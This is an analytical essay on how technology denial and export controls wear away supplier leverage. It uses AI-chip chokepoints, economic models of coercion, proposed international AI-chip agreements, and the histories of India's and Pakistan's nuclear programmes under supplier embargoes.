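# How supplier leverage decays: technology denial, domestic industries and new producers

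## What supplier leverage is and how it wears away

Supplier leverage is the power to change a buyer's conduct by supplying, withholding or setting conditions on a good that the buyer cannot readily replace. States have used it over nuclear fuel, computers, rocket parts and, more recently, the chips that run artificial intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) traces the idea to the economist Albert Hirschman. In 1945 Hirschman argued that when one trading partner needs the trade much more than the other, the less dependent partner can turn the difference into political power.

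The most important part of that definition is "cannot readily replace", because a country can sell a great deal of something and have very little leverage if buyers can get it elsewhere. In an interview published by the Japan Economic Foundation, the political scientist Henry Farrell compared coal with dollar clearing, the system through which banks settle payments in dollars. If Australia stopped selling coal to China, Chinese firms would be angry and pay more, but they would buy it from someone else. A global bank that lost access to dollar clearing would have no alternative and would stop being a global bank.

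Nuclear trade is an example of supplier leverage. Since 1992, the main nuclear exporters have sold significant new nuclear items to states without nuclear weapons only if the buyer accepts international inspection of all its nuclear activities. A government that wants one foreign reactor must therefore let inspectors into facilities that the seller did not help build.

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain held by so few producers that they can cut others off. The standard example is EUV lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines. Market share is only a rough guide to this power, because a firm with 95 per cent of a market holds a weak chokepoint if rivals could enter within a year. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026)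 adds other factors, including switching costs, inventories, the time a factory needs to approve a new supplier's product, and the time needed to build new capacity.

Technology denial means refusing to sell a technology, or the means of making it, to a chosen state or firm. In December 2024 Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to Chinese customers. New American export controls then effectively closed the Chinese market, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Denial is only one use of leverage. It is unusual because a supplier that will refuse to sell no matter what the buyer does is no longer bargaining.

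Indigenization or a new producer can end the buyer's dependence. Indigenization means replacing an imported technology with one made at home, whether copied, adapted or newly invented. India did this when it built its own cryogenic rocket engines after Russia, under American pressure, withdrew an offer to transfer the technology. A new producer is a maker outside the original supplier group that can sell to third countries. It can free every buyer it is willing to serve, while indigenization frees only one. China became a new producer of military drones while the United States was still restricting its own exports under a missile-control agreement. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists the spread of Chinese drones among the reasons given when Washington loosened its reading of the agreement's rules.

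### Supplier clubs

A refusal by one supplier achieves little if another fills the order, so suppliers form clubs that agree on lists of sensitive goods and on criteria for selling them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1975, the year after India's first nuclear test, and has 48 participating governments. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) says that its guidelines are not legally binding, that it takes no joint decisions on licences and that it has no mechanism for limiting supply. The Group of Seven industrial countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Its 35 members apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exports of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and they ban outright the export of factories for making them. Under a "no-undercut" rule, a member must consult any other member that has refused a sale before making that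 sale itself. CoCom, a committee of 17 states, restricted sales to the Soviet bloc from 1950 until March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with 33 founding members, including Russia. It covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, and has no named target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, the move away from CoCom brought "national discretion", under which no country can veto another's exports.

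These clubs can weaken from inside as well as outside. They change their lists by consensus, and Russia has used that rule to block additions. The research institute SIPRI calls this arguably their most significant problem. The European Union and a growing number of states have responded by adopting some of the blocked controls on their own. Outside the clubs, the number of capable sellers matters more than any rule. The European Leadership Network's *Reforming the London Club* (2023) notes that many states outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group can already export items useful to a weapons programme.

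### How an AI chip is made

AI chips are usually designed by American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, using specialised software for which MacroPolo names Cadence and Synopsys as the essential suppliers. A fabrication plant then builds the circuit in layers on a silicon wafer, using lithography machines to print each pattern. The most advanced plants need ASML's EUV machines. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. These chips need data quickly, so stacked memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is placed beside them. Three firms make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Finally, TSMC joins the logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

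Akimitsu measures concentration at several of these steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage market shares. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, which is about 2.4 for HBM. But export controls work through governments, so a count of firms may understate how easily three memory makers under two allied governments could be lined up against a buyer.

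China, like the United States and its allies, holds some of the chokepoints. It produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, and has used its controls on critical minerals to retaliate against American restrictions and to punish Japan. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), even the two leading AI producers, the United States and China, rely on foreign chokepoints.

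### Decay and acceleration

Writers on export controls often conflate two claims. One is that supplier leverage decays with or without denial, because the buyer eventually learns to make the good or someone else starts selling it. The other, acceleration, is that denial makes the leverage end sooner.

Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, treat decay and acceleration as separate claims. They expect denial to become less feasible as advanced capabilities spread, which is decay. They also conclude from the record since the Cold War that efforts at denial "spurred indigenous technology development", which is acceleration. Goswami, in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, shifts between the two claims, arguing that new technology spreads within a few years, which limits how long any denial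 can last, and that denial speeds up the creation of alternatives.

The two claims imply opposite policies for a supplier. If leverage decays at the same rate whatever the supplier does, holding back preserves nothing, so the supplier might as well use its leverage while it lasts. If denial speeds the loss, each refusal to sell reduces the leverage that remains, and continued sales might keep the buyer dependent for longer.

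Evidence for acceleration is much harder to find, because it requires an estimate of what the target would have built if supply had continued. If *D* is the number of years the target takes to do without the supplier under denial, and *S* is the number it would have taken with continued supply, acceleration is *S* − *D*. Only *D* can be observed. Suppose a country replaces an embargoed machine after 12 years. If it would otherwise have taken 25, the embargo shortened the suppliers' leverage by 13 years. If it would have taken 14, the embargo shortened it by two. If it would have taken ten, because its engineers would have learned from imported machines, the embargo prolonged the dependence.

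*S* − *D* may not always be positive. Denial gives domestic makers a captive market and usually a subsidy, but it also takes away the foreign parts, tools and teachers they would have learned from. Which effect is larger probably depends on the technology and on how much expertise the country already has.

Comparing states that suppliers refused with states that they served does not help much either. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says that almost all its members' refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside international inspection. Those states were already building and would probably have gone further than the average importer even without an embargo, so the comparison overstates how much denial provoked them. A better comparison is between restricted firms or products and similar ones that escaped the control. Even that can mislead, since a firm that sees another lose a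 supplier may start looking for a domestic one before it is restricted itself.

Gallagher and colleagues also find that denial slowed determined states, though it rarely stopped them. Denial can delay a state's access to a technology and still spur its domestic industry. If supply had continued, the state would have bought the technology early and developed its own industry late or never. Denial can therefore leave a state worse equipped for a decade but make it independent sooner.

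### Four measures of a domestic substitute

"Doing without the supplier" is still too vague to measure, and much of the disagreement about embargoes comes from people measuring different things. Four measures cover most of what the phrase can mean.

- Time to a first working unit: the years from the refusal until the country makes one example that does the job.
- Time to volume production: the years until its factories turn out the quantity it needs.
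- Cost premium: how much more the domestic substitute costs than the imported good would have.
- Frontier gap: how far the substitute lags behind the best product on the world market, in years or in performance.

Suppose a country loses access to foreign AI chips, and four years later one of its laboratories demonstrates a working chip of its own. The country still lacks an adequate supply for another seven years, until its factories reach 100,000 chips a year in year 11, although commentators declared the embargo a failure when the first chip appeared. Each domestic chip costs $45,000, compared with $30,000 for a foreign equivalent, so the country pays a premium of 50 per cent, or $1.5 billion a year. By then its chips are also six years behind the best foreign ones. The country would still give something up to regain access, so the supplier keeps some leverage, though less than it had at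 first.

How much each measure matters depends on the good. A state that wants a nuclear deterrent needs few weapons, will pay almost anything for them and need not match the best designs, so its first working weapon takes it most of the way. Training a leading AI model takes many chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the number at 10,000 or 100,000. A state that has made one working chip is still far from that number, which is a reason to be careful when applying lessons from nuclear embargoes to chips.

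The frontier gap is the trickiest of the four. As long as the best chips keep improving, a supplier can keep its leverage even as buyers master each older generation. But the gap matters less if the supplier wants to keep a buyer below some fixed level of capability. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Even at the low end, six years would cut the requirement about 700-fold, and a country with six-year-old chips might then have enough computing to reach that level.

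### What AI governance proposals assume

Several proposals for international control of AI assume that a few chip suppliers can enforce terms on everyone else. The clearest is Belfield's, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). It proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which participating states would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that meet agreed safety standards. Belfield thinks this would be easier to enforce than the NPT. Each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one. The chip supply chain firms are in five friendly places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

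*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement that relies on the same narrow supply chain and would bar sales to states that do not join. Among members, sales of chips would have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment would not. This distinction fits the way leverage decays, because chips are useful for only a few years before their owner must return to the supplier, while chipmaking equipment helps the buyer produce its own.

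Such schemes have time to work only if leverage decays slowly enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that developing chips with built-in monitoring and enforcement features would take 18 months to 4 years, and that getting enough of them into use would take another 4 years. The total, five and a half to eight years, is about as long as Ansari expects chipmaking to stay concentrated enough for the scheme to work. Barnett is more optimistic about the supply chain because new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature. That history offers some reassurance about entirely new methods of manufacture, but less about a determined state copying the existing one.

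Acceleration is the more awkward problem for these proposals, because enforcing the terms means denying chips to whoever rejects them. Belfield concedes that an agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic supply chains, but replies that American export controls have done so since October 2022, and that a domestic supply of advanced chips is "years if not decades away". This reply is somewhat convincing for China, but less so for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, large importers that Belfield thinks might resent the terms. An agreement that limited their access would give them a new reason to buy from a producer outside it, or to help fund one.

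## What economic models predict

Economic theory does not settle whether denial speeds the loss of supplier leverage. A cutoff makes replacing an import both more profitable and more difficult. Most models treat the added profit in much more detail than the added difficulty.

### How a cutoff can create a rival

A supplier's leverage starts to decay when its withdrawal raises prices. Buyers who lose their main supplier compete for whatever the others can offer, and they will pay more for a mediocre domestic version than they would have before. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, give a formula for the increase. If a supplier with a share *w* of a country's imports of some good withdraws, the effective price of those imports rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *w*))^(1/(σ − 1)), where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily buyers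 switch between foreign versions. For goods in general they set σ at 6, so a supplier with 90 per cent of the imports raises the price by about 60 per cent when it withdraws. For financial services, where substitutes are poor, they set σ at 1.78, and the same withdrawal raises the price about 19-fold.

An embargo also gives domestic makers customers they had little chance of winning. A factory manager normally prefers a foreign machine with a long record to a new domestic one, so the domestic firm doesn't get the orders it needs to improve. Under the theory of directed technical change, inventors put their effort where it is most profitable. Developing a new version of a good is more profitable when the good is expensive and when many people will buy the new version, and an embargo can create both conditions at home. Firms can try to copy the missing good or look for ways to do without it.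 Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, found that Chinese firms cut off from American goods patented more in both the restricted technologies and unrelated ones.

Orders matter because firms learn by producing. Suppose a firm's unit cost falls by 20 per cent each time its cumulative output doubles. Growing from 100 units to 1,600 takes four doublings, which cuts the cost to 41 per cent of its original level (0.8⁴). If competition from imports had held the firm to 200 units, its cost would have fallen only to 80 per cent. The time this takes depends on the size of the home market. A firm supplying a country that needs 500 units a year grows from 100 to 1,600 in three years, while one supplying a country that needs 50 a year takes thirty. An embargo on a large country is therefore more likely to produce a competitive industry than the same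 embargo on a small one.

A government that has lost one shipment will think it more likely that it will lose others, including shipments of goods still on sale. In an invented example, keeping a domestic industry alive costs a country 3 a year more than importing, but saves it 30 in any year of cutoff. If *p* is the yearly chance of a cutoff, the industry saves 30*p* a year on average, so it pays for itself once *p* exceeds 10 per cent. At 5 per cent the country does better to import. If a threatening speech by a foreign minister then raises the estimate to 15 per cent, the country should start building its own industry, even though every order is still arriving on time. Some evidence suggests that industries respond this way. Liu and colleagues cite work by Flynn and others, who found that American industries innovated more and relied less on imports from risky countries when foreign political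 risk rose.

Denial adds little to a country's incentive to build if the country has already passed the threshold. A country that puts the chance of a cutoff at 20 per cent has reason to build before any embargo, so an embargo can only make it build faster or spend more. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly argues that restrictions on AI chips strengthened China's incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement, but that this incentive was already very strong. If so, the controls sped up China's effort less than the size of that effort might suggest.

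Learning makes the change hard to reverse. Suppose experience cuts the domestic industry's extra cost from 3 a year to 1. The threshold then drops from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. A supplier that lifts its embargo and persuades the buyer that the chance of another is only 5 per cent will still not win the buyer back.

Governments usually have to make this calculation, because a firm that buys the cheaper import does not bear the whole national cost of depending on it. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality, and Kooi bases a model of national security policy on this one.

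### What a cutoff takes away

An embargo that protects a domestic maker from foreign competition can also cut off the inputs it needs. A chipmaker needs lithography machines, chemicals and design software. If the embargo covers those as well as chips, domestic makers cannot respond to high chip prices by producing more. Firms that used the imported good also produce less and have less to spend on research. Liu and colleagues cite two studies of Russian firms. Egorov and others documented harm from the export bans that followed the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though they did not study innovation. Nigmatulina found that sanctioned firms did better after 2014, but because the government subsidised them.

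Foreign partners are harder to replace than foreign goods because the supplier's technicians install machines, explain why they fail and pass on techniques that no manual contains. In the learning illustration, losing them would slow the firm's improvement. If each doubling of output cut cost by 10 per cent instead of 20, the firm's cost at 1,600 units would be 66 per cent of the starting figure, not 41.

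Domestic producers also lack scale, because a protected home market is smaller than the world market. Meanwhile, the foreign leader keeps learning too. If the leader is on the same 20 per cent learning curve and has already made 25,600 units, its unit cost is 17 per cent of the starting figure, and the domestic good still costs 2.4 times as much.

The best available product also keeps improving. If, for example, its performance doubles every two years and a follower is five years behind, the follower's product is worse by a factor of 2 to the power 2.5, or about 5.7. The follower must also double performance every two years to keep that gap from widening. Denial could shorten or lengthen the lag. A three-year lag would reduce the gap to 2.8-fold, and a seven-year lag would widen it to 11-fold.

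The gap depends heavily on how fast the leader advances. Ansari reports that the computing used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a five-year lag means a roughly thousand-fold gap in computing. Some of that growth comes from using more chips rather than better ones, so a follower with enough factories could close part of the gap.

### Hirschman on dependence

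Hirschman argued in 1945 that unequal dependence brings power, and he introduced the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how concentrated a country's trade is. According to Conversable Economist's *Geoeconomics and Rethinking the Logic of Trade* (2026), the index was originally meant to measure the economic power of nations, not firms. On today's scale, a country that buys 80 per cent of its imports from one partner and 20 per cent from another scores 6,800, while a country that buys equally from five partners scores 2,000.

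Hirschman drew from this the defensive rule that a small trading country should avoid having too large a share of its trade with any one great power. The offensive counterpart is that an exporter that wants power should arrange its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself. The Forge's *Getting Economics War Wrong* applies this second rule to the Confederacy's use of cotton in the American Civil War.

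Concentrated trade does not give a seller power if the good is ordinary and other sellers have plenty of it, as with Australian coal, or if the seller cannot afford to lose the revenue. The defensive rule of spreading purchases works only if other sellers exist, so a chipmaker cannot apply it to EUV machines, which only ASML sells. The chipmaker can accept the dependence, do without the machines, or help create a second maker, but Hirschman's account does not cover how long creating one would take.

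### Coercion that drives buyers away

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model how buyers defend themselves against coercion they anticipate. In their basic model, one dominant country, the hegemon, sells a service such as payments to many identical countries, each of which can also produce a version at home. The hegemon's version improves as more firms anywhere in the world use it, while the home version improves only with use at home. Every government first sets taxes and subsidies that it cannot change later. The hegemon then makes foreign firms a take-it-or-leave-it offer that requires them to pay or make some other concession to keep access. Firms then produce and trade.

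The hegemon can demand at most the difference between what a country's firms earn with access and what they would earn without it. If they earn 100 with access and would earn 60 without it, the hegemon demands 40 and the firms keep 60. A government that foresees this cares only about the 60, which it can raise by subsidising the home version and forbidding the foreign one, so that the home version gets all the use. If earnings without the hegemon rise to 75, the country gains 15, the hegemon loses its 40, and total earnings fall from 100 to 75. In the basic model every country does this, and they all end up worse off than they would have been without a hegemon threatening them.

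The hegemon can do better by credibly promising to take less. If it limits itself to 10 of the 100, the firms keep 90, which is better than 75, and the country continues to buy. Clayton and colleagues see international organisations partly as rules that a powerful state accepts because they keep its customers from leaving. By the same reasoning, a supplier probably loses less leverage by publishing fixed conditions for sale than by adding buyers to a blacklist without warning.

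In this model, countries leave because they expect the hegemon to pressure them, even if it never cuts anyone off. The model is therefore good support for the claim that threats erode leverage, but much less direct support for the claim that denial does. Clayton and colleagues assume that no one can build a new financial system after a cutoff within the period they consider, and they suggest that later measurements of power could include time to build. The model does not predict whether the buyer would become independent in five years or twenty-five.

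The decoupling result depends on several other assumptions. In the general version of the model, if there are no economies of scale and firms' decisions do not affect prices, the best defensive policy is to do nothing, because the government cannot improve the home alternative. If buyers could bargain for part of the gains from trade, they would keep a reason to import. The model also assumes that each firm is so small that the hegemon loses nothing by cutting it off. Refusing to supply a country the size of China costs the supplier's own firms a lot of sales, which should make the threat less believable, although American governments have shown since October 2022 that they will accept some of that cost.

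The price formula implies that a supplier providing 90 per cent of a country's imported financial services can raise their effective price about 19-fold by withdrawing, while one providing 80 per cent can raise it only about 8-fold. Clayton and colleagues conclude that an alternative provider with a tenth of the market is enough for a small or medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. A new producer could therefore greatly reduce the incumbents' leverage while its sales were still far below theirs.

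The calculation treats the buyer as too small to affect prices, so it assumes the alternative provider can always serve it. This may not hold for chips, because production capacity is limited. A new chipmaker with a tenth of the market might be able to supply the United Arab Emirates, but not every country that the incumbents refused at the same time. The paper's main estimates of American and Chinese power don't help much here either, because they combine all goods with non-financial services.

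Under the same theory, a supplier can preserve its leverage by selling more. Cheap exports keep foreign makers small and their customers dependent, which Clayton and colleagues suggest could justify Chinese subsidies to manufacturers that export. A supplier that refuses to sell gives up this advantage, but refusing may still be right if it cares more about what the buyer would do with the good than about keeping leverage. The general version of the theory covers this case by allowing the hegemon to want some foreign activity, such as military research, to shrink.

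### Preparing in peacetime

Liu and colleagues describe *Strategic (Dis)Integration*, a 2024 paper by John Sturm Becko and Daniel O'Connor, as a model in which governments choose peacetime trade and industrial policy for the leverage it will give them in future conflicts. The paper concentrates on how a powerful country builds up its means of pressure. A supplier may therefore accept a worse deal today to have a more dependent customer when a dispute comes.

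*Strategic Resilience*, by Becko and O'Connor, models the policy of a small country facing a large partner that uses trade taxes to get better prices for itself and to extract concessions on matters other than trade. The small country's best policy depends on how much the two disagree about those concessions. If they disagree little or not at all, it subsidises investment only to improve its trading prices over time. With somewhat more disagreement, it subsidises equipment that would be useful if trade stopped altogether. With still more, it adds subsidies that worsen its trading prices but prevent the partner from coercing it. When the disagreement is very large, it returns to the first policy, presumably because a country that would never give way has little to gain from protecting itself against demands.

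In a related model of war by Besancenot and Vranceanu, described in ESSEC Knowledge's *Economic Decoupling and National Interest*, a country can reduce its dependence on a possible attacker before any conflict occurs. This hurts in peacetime but makes a promise to resist credible. If both sides are fully informed, reducing dependence deters the attacker only when the two economies are neither too closely nor too loosely connected. Preparation is therefore worthwhile only for some countries. A study that averages over many targets could find a small effect even if a few countries had responded strongly and the rest not at all.

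These conclusions would fail if the small country could not finish building the industry in time. A government that needs ten years but gets two pays for the industry and still faces the cutoff. *Strategic Resilience* also considers a partner that wants a concession. If the supplier instead wants to deny the target the good altogether, there may be nothing to concede, and the country has reason to prepare however much the two disagree about other things.

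### Strict and lax controls

A supplier that wants to withhold a good and also keep its leverage has to decide how strict its controls should be. Lax controls are easier to get around. For AI chips, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists smuggling, using chips that the rules do not cover, and renting computing power from cloud providers. Strict controls close some of these routes but give the buyer more reason to produce the good itself. In the illustration with the 10 per cent threshold, the supplier would tighten its controls only until the buyer put the chance of a full cutoff just below 10 per cent.

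Economists have found other reasons to stop short of a ban. Alekseev's *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* studies taxes on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. In a simple two-country case, the best tax balances how central the good is to the military against how much the tax distorts the economy.

The advice to stop just below the threshold is hard to follow because the supplier does not know where the threshold is, and it will differ from one good to the next. A government planning a factory that will run for decades also considers how the controls may tighten, so a mild restriction that looks like the first of many may provoke it as much as a ban. If the target has already committed to building, leniency no longer preserves dependence and only lets more of the good through. This strengthens the case for strictness, at least for the tools that the builder still needs.

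The effect also depends on which goods the supplier refuses to sell. If it stops selling chips but keeps selling chipmaking machines, domestic makers gain a captive market and the means to serve it. If it sells the chips but refuses the machines, domestic makers have to compete with the best imports without having the best tools. The buyer's government can still defeat this second policy by shutting out the imported chips, as governments do with the hegemon's services in Clayton and colleagues' basic model.

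## Nuclear embargoes on India, Pakistan and South Africa

India, Pakistan and South Africa all started their nuclear programmes with foreign help, lost much of it in the 1970s, and kept going. This is weak evidence that the embargoes backfired, because each government had committed itself to the core of its programme before its suppliers withdrew, and India and Pakistan kept receiving help from countries that did not join the embargo. Better evidence that the embargoes sped up domestic development comes from what these states built later, especially South Africa's plants for making power-station fuel.

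Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need fuel in which that share has been raised to 3 to 5 per cent, a process called enrichment. Reactors that use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, can run on natural uranium. Weapons can be made from highly enriched uranium or from plutonium, a metal that forms inside reactor fuel.

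### India before and after the 1974 test

Much of India's early nuclear equipment came from abroad, according to a chronology by the Wisconsin Project, which tracks weapons programmes. Canada supplied a research reactor, CIRUS, which started up in 1960 with American heavy water. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched fuel for a power station at Tarapur, where General Electric built two reactors that began operating in 1969. A Canadian state company then worked with India on two heavy-water reactors in Rajasthan, the first of which started up in 1972.

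India intended to stop needing this help. In 1954 Homi Bhabha, the founder of the programme, proposed moving in three stages from imported reactor designs to reactors fuelled by thorium, which India has in abundance. The government adopted the plan in 1958 and chose heavy-water reactors for the first stage in 1964, ten years before any embargo. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India* explains that these reactors needed no enriched fuel and that Indian industry could already build them. Tellis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India*, adds a military reason. A reactor that needed no imported fuel could stay outside international inspection, and it produced plutonium as a by-product.

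In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the Canadian research reactor. Canada's engineers left, and the United States later stopped supplying fuel for Tarapur. The test also led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), US Secretary of State Kissinger told the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards on India had also been "lousy". Kissinger then approved secret talks among the main exporters. The group began with seven members: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

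France was the hardest to persuade and the most important, because it had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and could undercut the other suppliers. French diplomats worried about joining what would look like a cartel of nuclear "haves". France joined after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, which kept its rules close to what the most reluctant member would accept. The guidelines of autumn 1975 called for restraint in selling the most sensitive technology and listed goods that would require international inspection. George Vest, the State Department official who assessed them, thought they closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing weapons on its own.

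The group stopped meeting in 1978, partly because members disagreed over whether to require inspections of all a buyer's nuclear facilities. It met again only after the Gulf War exposed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme. India built its first domestic reactors while the group was largely inactive, although members could still follow the guidelines on their own.

The embargo on India had large gaps, although Gopalakrishnan (2002), in *Evolution of the Indian Nuclear Power Program*, calls it a comprehensive ban. In September 1976 the Soviet Union promised 256 tons of heavy water for the Rajasthan reactors, and by 1983 it had delivered 131 tons. France took over the supply of fuel for Tarapur in 1982 and stopped in 1994, after which China and then Russia supplied it. The Wisconsin Project also reports that India smuggled in heavy water between 1982 and 1987. In 1988 India signed an agreement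 for two Russian power reactors of 1,000 megawatts each. India lost its Canadian partners and most of the world market because of the embargo, but it always had some suppliers.

India completed the second Rajasthan reactor, then built its own versions at Madras and later at Narora. The table uses the date each reactor first supplied the grid.

| Reactor | First supplied the grid | Years after the test |
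|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan 2, begun with Canada | November 1980 | 6.5 |
| Madras 1, the first largely domestic reactor | July 1983 | 9 |
| Narora 1, the first of a standard Indian design | July 1989 | 15 |
| Tarapur 4, the first of 540 megawatts | June 2005 | 31 |
| Kakrapar 3, the first of 700 megawatts | January 2021 | 47 |

The early domestic reactors had a capacity of 220 megawatts. India took nine years to build a working substitute but nearly half a century to reach 700 megawatts, while other countries routinely build reactors of 1,000 megawatts or more. India did better with heavy water. In about 20 years it went from importing heavy water to exporting it, opening new plants in 1978, 1985, 1987 and 1991 and winning orders from South Korea by the mid-1990s.

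### The 8,000 megawatts

In 1954 Bhabha promised that India would have 8,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1980. The Centre for Air Power Studies, an Indian research institute, puts the capacity at about 600 megawatts in 1979–80 and no more than 950 by 1987. In 2024 Tellis counted 7,425 megawatts, which supplied about 3 per cent of the country's electricity.

India's nuclear officials usually blame the embargo for the shortfall. Tellis thinks there is much truth in this, but points out that it contradicts the popular belief that the programme was always self-reliant, because losing foreign help could have held India back for decades only if the programme depended on it. Tellis finds that it did, from the first research reactor to the Canadian reactor design behind most of the present fleet. Even so, after 1974 Indian engineers redesigned major parts of that reactor, scaled it up twice and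 built their own heavy-water and enrichment plants.

The embargo also only partly excuses India's record, because much of what went wrong was domestic. Reactors cost a great deal before they earn anything, and Indian governments were reluctant to pay for them when other electricity was cheaper. Land was expensive, and local opposition was common. The state nuclear company had to borrow, and sometimes paid more in interest than it did for components. It ordered reactors one at a time or in very small numbers, often to changing designs, so its suppliers never had the steady orders that would have lowered their costs. The captive market created by the embargo was of little use to domestic firms because the government bought so few reactors.

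The dates also count against the excuse, because Bhabha's target of 8,000 megawatts by 1980 was out of reach before Canada withdrew. A reactor takes most of a decade to build, so India would have needed most of that capacity under construction before the 1974 test. It had only a handful of reactors finished or under way.

Reactors that India completed itself have added capacity faster since the embargo ended in 2008, but not by as much as one would expect if the embargo had been the main obstacle. On the World Nuclear Association's figures, they added about 3,300 megawatts between the 1974 test and the end of the embargo, or 95 a year, and about 2,500 megawatts in the 18 years since, or 140 a year. The comparison is imperfect because the first reactors to open after 2008 were already under construction and a 2010 liability law discouraged foreign companies from selling to India. Even so,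 18 years is long enough that removing the main obstacle should have made a bigger difference.

The embargo's effect is clearer in how well the reactors ran. Until the mid-1990s their capacity factors, the share of full-power output they actually produced, were among the lowest in the world. The World Nuclear Association attributes this to the technical difficulties of isolation. The average then rose from 60 per cent in 1995 to 85 per cent in 2001–02, equivalent to about 40 per cent more electricity from the same reactors. The embargo was still in force, so Indian operators seem to have learned by experience much of what foreign partners might have taught them sooner.

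The extra amount India paid to build its own reactors instead of importing them is harder to estimate. The two domestic 540-megawatt reactors at Tarapur cost about $1,200 per kilowatt. One estimate puts the two Russian reactors at Kudankulam at about $1,650 per kilowatt, but long delays had inflated that figure. On this evidence, the domestic reactors were not more expensive to build. The extra expense came from years of poor output and from heavy water. For about three decades after its early shortages, India made more heavy water than it needed, which Tellis says added substantially to the price of its nuclear power.

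### The 2008 waiver

By the time of its second round of nuclear tests in 1998, India had ten reactors operating and six under construction. The Delhi Policy Group, an Indian think tank, argues that the country could by then expand its nuclear power programme without foreign technology and lacked only uranium. Between 2008 and 2010 India's reactors ran below capacity for lack of fuel. The suppliers' remaining leverage had shifted from technology, which India could learn, to uranium.

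By then the United States wanted India as a partner. In September 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India agreed to inspection of its civilian plants only. By 2017, India had 14 reactors under inspection that ran on imported uranium and eight others that ran on Indian uranium. After 34 years, the suppliers obtained inspection of civilian plants in return for lifting the embargo, but they accepted a nuclear-armed India with no limit on its weapons, the outcome the embargo was meant to prevent.

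In August 2026 India had 24 reactors with a capacity of 8.78 gigawatts and nine more under construction with 7.5 gigawatts, according to IANS's *Nine nuclear reactors under construction as India advances to 100 GW capacity* (2026). Its target is 100 gigawatts by 2047, and a law of December 2025 allows private companies to build and own reactors. Domestic industry is involved throughout. World Nuclear News' *Multiple milestones for India's nuclear projects* (2026) reports that a state factory is making steam-generator tubes for the new 700-megawatt reactors. India can build its own reactors but still prefers to import some. Four of the nine under construction are Russian, and at 1 gigawatt each they account for more than half of the new capacity.

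### Pakistan

Pakistan had much less to lose than India. Canada had built its one power reactor, at Karachi, and the reactor was under international inspection. Pakistan had also made an agreement with France, and the new suppliers' club left that agreement to separate talks between governments.

Pakistan decided to build a weapon before the export controls. NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Overview* quotes Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later the country's leader, saying in 1965 that Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" if necessary to match an Indian bomb. After India defeated Pakistan in December 1971, Bhutto told the nuclear establishment to produce a device within three years. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission set up a task force in March 1974, two months before India's test and more than a year before the suppliers agreed on their guidelines. India's test both strengthened Pakistan's resolve and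 led to the export controls, so it is difficult to separate the effects of the two after 1974.

The commission first tried to obtain plutonium, and the new controls slowed it down. Pakistan did not open a reactor dedicated to producing plutonium until 1998, 24 years after it set up the task force. The United States also pressed other suppliers to block particular exports to Pakistan, even after the club stopped meeting.

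Pakistan's enrichment work went faster because the knowledge came from Europe. A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a subsidiary of the European enrichment company URENCO, and returned to Pakistan with designs and business contacts. The programme then evaded export controls to buy equipment abroad. From the late 1970s China also provided equipment, expertise and help with weapons. By the early 1980s Pakistan had a secret enrichment plant. Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, within weeks of India's second round of tests. By then Khan's network had begun selling the technology to others.

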